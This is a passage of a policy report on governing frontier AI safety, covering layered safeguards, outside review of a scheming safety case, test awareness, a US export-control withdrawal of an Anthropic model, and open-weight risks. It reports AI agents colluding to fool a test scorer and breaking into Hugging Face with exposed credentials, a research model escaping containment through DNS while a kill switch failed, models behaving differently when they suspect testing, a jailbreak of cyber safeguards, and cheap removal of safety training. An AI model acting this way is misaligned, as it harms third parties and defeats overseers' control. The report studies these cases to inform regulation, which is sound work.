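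Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent of the harmful actions together missed 5.2 percent, nearly five times the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent. A judge paired with fixed rules that look for particular patterns in the text missed 1.3 percent, close to the rate expected for independent layers.

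A developer would therefore probably gain more by adding a different kind of safeguard, such as an identity check, than a second language model that looks for the same warning signs. But Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defences. A real jailbreaker searches for requests that get past every layer, so even very different layers could do worse than these figures. The most reliable evidence comes from a red team attacking all the layers together.

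### Developers who judge their own work

A company that wants to launch a product has a reason to find its own safety case convincing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of one such case. Google DeepMind had published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini's test results showed it did not have both.

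The six reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They challenged the assumption that severe harm requires stealth, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone having to hide anything. They also judged that the tests gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use.

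Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed many of the gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision or only as research. They were a small group with little access to the company, yet they found serious problems, which is a strong argument for outside review. Reviewers can go further by writing a counter-case, the best argument they can make that the system is unsafe, and asking the developer to answer it.

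The Code already requires some outside evidence. Independent evaluators must test a systemic-risk model unless it is similarly safe to a reference model or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After launch, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. The company normally can't delay publishing the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules let outsiders challenge the evidence, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

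A part-time review could finish after the next model has arrived. The DeepMind review took about four person-months of work, spread over three months, which is longer than the gap between GPT-5.6's wider launch and Astra's release. Six people working full-time might have done it in about three weeks.

Critics also say that writing a safety case distracts people from looking for evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt has objected to safety cases partly for this reason. Engineers in older industries use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, not just because the test flights didn't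 crash. For an AI model, that would mean recording decisions about training data and methods while developers can still change them, rather than starting the case a month before launch.

### Models that recognise tests

A red team's results are useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users, but models sometimes notice that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 percent of transcripts from one of Anthropic's evaluations. It also describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

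The evidence on how much suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent of the others. If it were always suspicious in tests and never in use, tests would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. But the suspicious episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably meant to carry out a dangerous instruction as part of the test, and did so.

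*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers inserted or removed a model's written thoughts about being tested. This changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so searching its written reasoning can't rule out that it did.

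Clymer and colleagues claim in their case that the assistant behaves the same in tests and in use. They argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that would lead it to help novices cause a disaster, and that models in 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first argument is still reasonable for misuse by novices, but the second needs new evidence for each generation of models. Neither would be enough for a case about a model's own misbehaviour.

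Better tests can reduce the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six ways of measuring test awareness barely agreed. It recommends rewriting test prompts to resemble real use, varying their format, and adding control prompts. Developers can also compare test results with samples of real traffic after launch. If the two differ, the developer should narrow its safety claim, according to *The Evaluation Differential*. Heron's developer could then claim that Heron refuses harmful requests in tests, but would need other evidence, such as a separate classifier's results, to claim that Heron's users are unlikely to get harmful help.

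### Disasters with no track record

Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because millions have happened. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted catastrophes, and a year without a successful attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works. In the worked example, counting attacks that would happen without Heron, the chance of such a year is about 75 percent if the safeguard holds and still about 33 percent if half the attackers get past it. Several such years would be better evidence, but the company will have replaced the model by then.

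Developers can learn more from the events that come before a disaster. Account bans and jailbreaks offered for sale are common enough to count, and developers can measure how long engineers take to block each jailbreak. The Code tells signatories to consider near misses and suggests searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. If Heron's developer predicted that a jailbreak would appear twice a year and found one every two weeks, it would know its estimate was wrong long before anyone succeeded in an attack.

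This works better for cyberattacks, where smaller incidents are frequent, than for biological weapons. It also works poorly when an attacker needs only a few answers and can act within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify for such threats, because the developer would probably find out too late to respond. The developer would need stronger protection before launch, such as giving the dangerous abilities only to vetted users.

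## What happened when the US government judged a safeguard inadequate?

In June 2026 the US government decided that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model already in public use, were inadequate. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide the same day. No federal law set a standard for such safeguards. The government used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. It has not published the standard that Fable failed or the one it met less than three weeks later.

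### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump had signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above it. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

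The order created a trigger but does not specify what safeguards a covered model needs, how to judge them, or what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

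### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy stressed that the cyber abilities of every leading model were a concern, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

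Accounts of the next day conflict. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

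At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable or Mythos, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the specific concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

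The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. A US official told Axios that when Amodei realised what the letter meant and called Lutnick that night, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, Axios (2026)).

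The order was probably not only a judgment on Fable's safeguards, because it also covered Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that officials had already lost trust in Anthropic after it gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

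### How serious the weakness was

The fullest public account is *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. It reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic had described the finding as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and had not mentioned exploit code.

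This evidence suggests that the weakness gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Cybersecurity experts similarly told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same issue.

However, weaker models will match a powerful model on easy problems whether or not its safeguards have failed. Officials needed to know whether the same technique would get Fable to help with hard targets, where the weaker models would fall behind, and the comparison did not show this. Anthropic said the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities and allowed only routine defensive work, but it did not publish the tests behind that judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that if Fable's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the risk could be large enough to prompt government intervention. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has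 not made the results public.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, as part of a common scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding, on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeds up even experts | Low in Anthropic's tests; no public results on harder targets |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
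| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Already widely known online | Unknown, though Amazon found it within about two days of launch |

A flaw that scored low on the first two criteria would normally call for a quick repair. But in June officials had no agreed scale for scoring flaws, and the company under investigation should not be the only one assigning the scores.

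### One flaw among several defences

Anthropic had said at launch that it did not expect Fable to resist every jailbreak. It aimed to make narrow jailbreaks the only easy kind, and to use monitoring to catch those that worked. The US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present.

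Anthropic has the stronger argument about the general standard. RAND's rule that a whole system fails if any one layer fails suits model weights, because a theft cannot be undone. A jailbreak of a hosted model is usually a smaller loss, since the company can ban the account and fix the weakness. A regulator therefore has to consider which defences an attacker would still face after getting past the first.

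Sometimes very little can be done after a safeguard is bypassed. If a single reply contains a working attack on a hospital's software, monitoring may identify the user but cannot take the code back. A narrow bypass that produced such code could justify a drastic response, so the lack of tests on harder targets matters a great deal.

### What satisfied the department

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, said the first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then made further changes, which the heads of various agencies gradually approved.

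On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos again, writing that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list of institutions at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable became available again the next day.

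The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well Fable handles variations on the technique. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had found inadequate, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

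Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. None sets a measurable level of robustness. Anthropic separately promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government testing.

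Cooperation seems to have mattered a good deal. While the models were offline, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough if perfect resistance to jailbreaks proved impossible. In September, Lutnick told Axios in an interview, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). Another developer could learn from this to take officials' calls seriously, but it still wouldn't know how robust its filters must be.

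### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI more gently over GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch while the administration was still building its framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

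OpenAI agreed to the limits without a legal order, though its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's customers did not lose any tool they were already using.

On the public evidence, the government treated GPT-5.6 more leniently than Fable, even though GPT-5.6 had the more serious known weaknesses. The jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 before launch were universal, while Anthropic described the flaw in Fable as narrow. There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported, officials had been previewing GPT-5.6 for a month, and they may have considered Fable's underlying abilities more dangerous. Without published criteria, nobody outside the process can check whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

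### Licensing without published criteria

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. In October the government had still not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues at more length that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it.

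The best support for this view comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In July he told a congressional committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). This warning gives developers little reason to treat the framework as optional.

Secret criteria also make it impossible to rule out favouritism. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the export controls. That may be true, but it would be much easier to believe if the government had published its criteria.

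The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, and it had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or code. The department could argue that answers alone are enough for distillation, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

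Officials have reasons to act quickly and disclose little. While a bypass works, each day of consultation gives attackers another day to use it, and a detailed public explanation could help them find it. If officials published their test, developers could train models to pass it. Kessler testified that letters like Lutnick's do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, which helps explain how Lutnick could act a day after Jassy's call. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

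These reasons justify hiding the bypass and the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules. The government could state how severe a jailbreak must be before it intervenes, and what a company must show to have an order lifted, without helping attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models independently, while federal agencies keep the final decision, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

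### Remedies short of withdrawal

A White House official called the export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In principle, the government could instead have set a deadline for a repair and required withdrawal only if Anthropic missed it. The 90-minute ultimatum that Anthropic describes was far too short to train and test a new classifier.

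It could also have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until the repair was ready, as Fable already did with requests that its classifiers blocked. Some dangerous requests disguised as ordinary programming would still have reached Fable, but people using it for translation or tax questions would have noticed no change.

Mythos needed separate treatment. If officials distrusted one telecommunications company, they could have had Anthropic remove that customer, which Anthropic says it had already done, or limited access to an approved list from the start. They adopted such a list two weeks later. In the meantime, organisations using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it because of a weakness in a different version.

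Mayer Brown suggests that in future cases the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering any model with those features. Article 93 of the EU AI Act already gives the European Commission milder options than a recall.

Developers can also make narrower orders more practical by verifying their customers in advance. Lutnick's letter applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off Americans too because it could not tell the two groups apart. A company that had already verified its business customers could have kept serving those it knew were exempt, and a regulator could have written the order to account for them.

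## What changes when a model stays inside the company or its weights are published?

Rules written for a hosted service miss much of the danger from models that are still in development or whose weights have been published. Filters, account bans and recalls all act on a service that the developer runs for its customers. A model in development has no customers yet, but it may already be able to attack other people's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on a machine the developer cannot reach.

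### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use a computer to work through a long task. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but it accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them all with software. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were mostly trying to fool the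 program that scored the test, and looked for clues about it in private data on Hugging Face.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as out of scope and unethical, but more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board at that stage quickly joined in.

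OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But it could have examined the software service more closely. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the service had become unstable and stopped on 4 July, and that OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day. The test that led to the break-in started three days later.

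The most obvious missing protection was real isolation. The agents also used the software service to reach the internet, so one weak component let them past both the barrier between agents and the barrier around them all. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. OpenAI also lacked a way to notice the attack and stop it in time.

A rule that applied only before release would not have helped much, because the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The filters on OpenAI's public products were also irrelevant, because no customer request was involved.

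The outside investigation was unusually open but narrow in scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could redact non-public information from what the investigators published. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs, so the evidence that those repairs work comes mostly from OpenAI.

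### OpenAI's new rules

In November OpenAI described how it now protects a model at three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing on isolated machines | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
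| External deployment | Use by customers | The model's trained behaviour, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives three reasons for being strict at the research stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

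OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. These findings suggest that the tests are demanding and that a company can spend months strengthening its isolation and still have gaps.

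OpenAI announced stricter isolation in August, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 20 September, a research model used a mistake it found in the settings of the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers.

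The replacement is a central halt system for all research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off the model at the shared computing system, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If the halt system fails, the models' output also stops.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. If detection took 15 minutes again, the model would have that long before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a human decision but doesn't speed up detection.

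OpenAI has gone less far with safety cases. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and in September OpenAI was still working on a framework for them.

The reviews can affect whether a company releases a model. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Outsiders will find it harder to judge reviews done before internal use, because the public may never hear of a model that fails one.

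### Which of these a regulator could test

All five measures could go into a rule, but an inspector could test some of them much better than others.

| Measure | Possible rule | Test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training | No route from training machines to the internet | Try to send data out, including through shared services | Machines the company has not disclosed |
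| Containment tests | Test before each major run and after each major change | Plant a harmless gap and see whether the testers find it | Gaps unlike the planted one |
| Halt | All output stops within a stated time of an order | Hold an unannounced drill, then repeat it with the halt system disabled | Slow detection |
| Safety documentation | File it before training continues | Check the date, then have experts challenge the argument | Risks nobody has thought of |
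| Review before wider use | Named reviewers approve each stage | Compare approvals with records of who used the model | Reviewers who approve everything |

The halt is the easiest requirement to turn into law because an inspector can time it, which leaves little to dispute. The drill should begin with a simulated escape rather than an order to stop, so that the measured time includes detection. A rule could then set one time limit for the whole response and let the company decide which part to speed up.

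A ban on live internet access is almost as clear, although it makes research less convenient. A company training a model to search the web would have to build an offline copy of enough web pages for the model to practise on. OpenAI can afford that, but it could be a serious burden for a smaller developer, so it makes sense to limit the ban to models with strong hacking abilities. Even a perfect ban would not be enough for internal deployment, because staff then deliberately give the model access to the internet and the company's own code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

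An inspector can easily confirm that a review took place or that a safety document exists. Judging their quality involves all the difficulties of judging a safety case, and the model may also change every day during training.

A rule for internal models must also take effect before release, and even before capability tests, because the tests themselves can be dangerous, as when agents taking one attacked Hugging Face. A regulator could require containment from the start of any training run above a compute threshold, and whenever a developer lets a model trained above that threshold run code. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review mitigations before extensive internal use, but it does not require isolation or a working way to halt the model.

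### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Bonta argues this is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

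A public nuisance claim could cover conduct that SB 53 barely addresses, because the state is asking a court to decide that OpenAI endangered the public, regardless of what the company's published plan said. If Attorney General Rob Bonta wins, the judge could in effect set containment rules for OpenAI, but other developers would have to guess how far those rules applied to them.

Much may depend on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". The trouble with the software service days earlier supports his claim, as does a New York Times report, cited by Lau and colleagues, that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

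OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Anthropic and Google have disclosed that their own models broke into or probed outside systems without authorisation. These disclosures make OpenAI look less unusual, but they don't help it much in arguing that the behaviour was unforeseeable. If the whole industry knew that models might behave this way, OpenAI had more reason to prepare for it.

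### Proposals for containment and shutdown

Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the break-in by seeking to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Lau and colleagues report that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered work on shutdown mechanisms.

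The September escape is a good argument for having separate requirements for containment and shutdown. The network settings failed to contain the model, and the company then struggled to stop it. A legal power to order a shutdown would have made little difference if the company's own switch did not work, so a shutdown law should require companies to run regular drills as well as obey orders.

It should also state who may order a shutdown and what must stop. Halting one training job does little harm beyond the lost time, but shutting down a model that hospitals and software companies depend on could do a great deal of harm, as Anthropic's customers found on a smaller scale in June. A shutdown order also cannot stop copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

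### Safeguards after publication

Suppose Heron's developer publishes its weights. The output filter is a separate program on the developer's servers, so a criminal can run Heron elsewhere without it. People running their own copies don't need an account, so the developer can't ban them or monitor their conversations. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can repair its own copy and ask websites to remove the old one, but it cannot change or recall the copies on other people's machines.

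In the earlier worked estimate, Heron's safeguards cut its added harm from 1.8 successful attacks a year to 0.09. Publishing the weights would undo most of that reduction, and the risk would last as long as Heron remained useful to criminals.

The EU's Code ends its security duties once a model's weights are published, because those duties exist to prevent unauthorised copying and anyone can then download the weights. The rest of the Code still applies. Before publishing, a signatory must decide that the systemic risk is acceptable, taking into account that anyone will be able to retrain the model. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk.

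### Training the safeguards away

A model with published weights keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it cheaply. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov used a single graphics chip to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 3, which took one minute for the version with 8 billion weights and 30 minutes for the version with 70 billion. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the longer job would cost $1.50.

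Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attackers and reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of steps of further training. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues then found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. A regulator should therefore be wary if a developer has tested its safeguards against only one method of removing them.

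### Removing knowledge before training

A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help with biological weapons, then used a classifier to select which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

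The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training, with more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that developers apply after the main training.

The formula for training compute shows what such an attack would cost. For one of these small models, it requires about:

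6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours, for about $26 at the same rental price. Attacking a model with Heron's 300 billion weights would take about 375 chip-hours and cost about $1,100. An attacker could easily afford to go further than the researchers did. Finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and knowing how to use them would be harder, and would stop many amateurs but probably not a state.

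The method has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts, so a criminal could connect one to a search tool or paste in a scientific paper. The models were also much smaller than the best open ones, which may be better at working out what is missing. Finally, the results concern biology, and a developer could hardly remove the knowledge behind cyberattacks in the same way, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing or repairing it.

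Developers also have to filter training data before anyone can measure what the finished model can do. A rule that required filtering only after a model crossed a capability threshold would force the developer to train the model again. Training compute is a better trigger here, despite its faults, because a developer can estimate it in advance. The rule could then apply to any developer that plans to publish the weights of a very large model.

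### The case for openness

Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Researchers outside the company can examine the model, repeat one another's experiments and adapt it without asking permission. A hospital can run it on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. And nobody can suddenly cut off users' access, as happened when Anthropic's customers lost Fable and Mythos in a single day.

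Open models can also help with defence. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents. A defender in that position may need to analyse malicious code immediately, and a hosted model's filters might block the request. Vetted access could solve this, but only for organisations that have already been approved.

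Supporters of openness also argue that a published model adds little risk if it is well behind the best closed ones. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the gap, which can differ from one ability to another. An open model might nearly match the best closed ones on general benchmarks but be well behind at hacking.

Suppose open models were six months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Safeguards on a closed model would still be useful, because they would give defenders six months to find and fix software flaws before attackers got an equally capable model without safeguards. But a regulator that focused on the safeguards and neglected the fixes would waste most of that time.

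The gap also affects how long the Code's security duties apply to a closed model, since they lapse once a more capable model can be downloaded. A company that compared only general benchmark scores might claim this exemption while its model was still much better at hacking than any open model. The Commission could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each dangerous ability separately.

A committee of the UK House of Commons has called for stronger safeguards before irreversible release. Being stricter here is reasonable because a developer can still correct a mistake with a hosted model but can't recall published weights. Before publication, the developer could be required to let skilled testers retrain the model to remove its refusals and measure what it can then do. It could also host the model for several months first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only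 if the results were reassuring. Legitimate users would have to wait for the weights, and the delay would achieve little if a rival had already published an equally capable model.

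## How detailed should the rules be, and who should set and check them?

Legislators can require a developer to install a specific control, achieve a specific outcome, or publish a mitigation plan and follow it. Rule-makers need to know which controls work before they specify one, and inspectors need a way to measure any outcome the law requires. Requiring a published plan leaves most of the decisions to the developer.

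The laws in force mix these approaches. The EU's Code first states an outcome, "adequate cybersecurity protection" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025), and then lists controls in an appendix. California relies mainly on published plans.

### One security duty written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop thieves from copying Heron's weights, which fill 600 gigabytes at two bytes each. It could write any of these rules:

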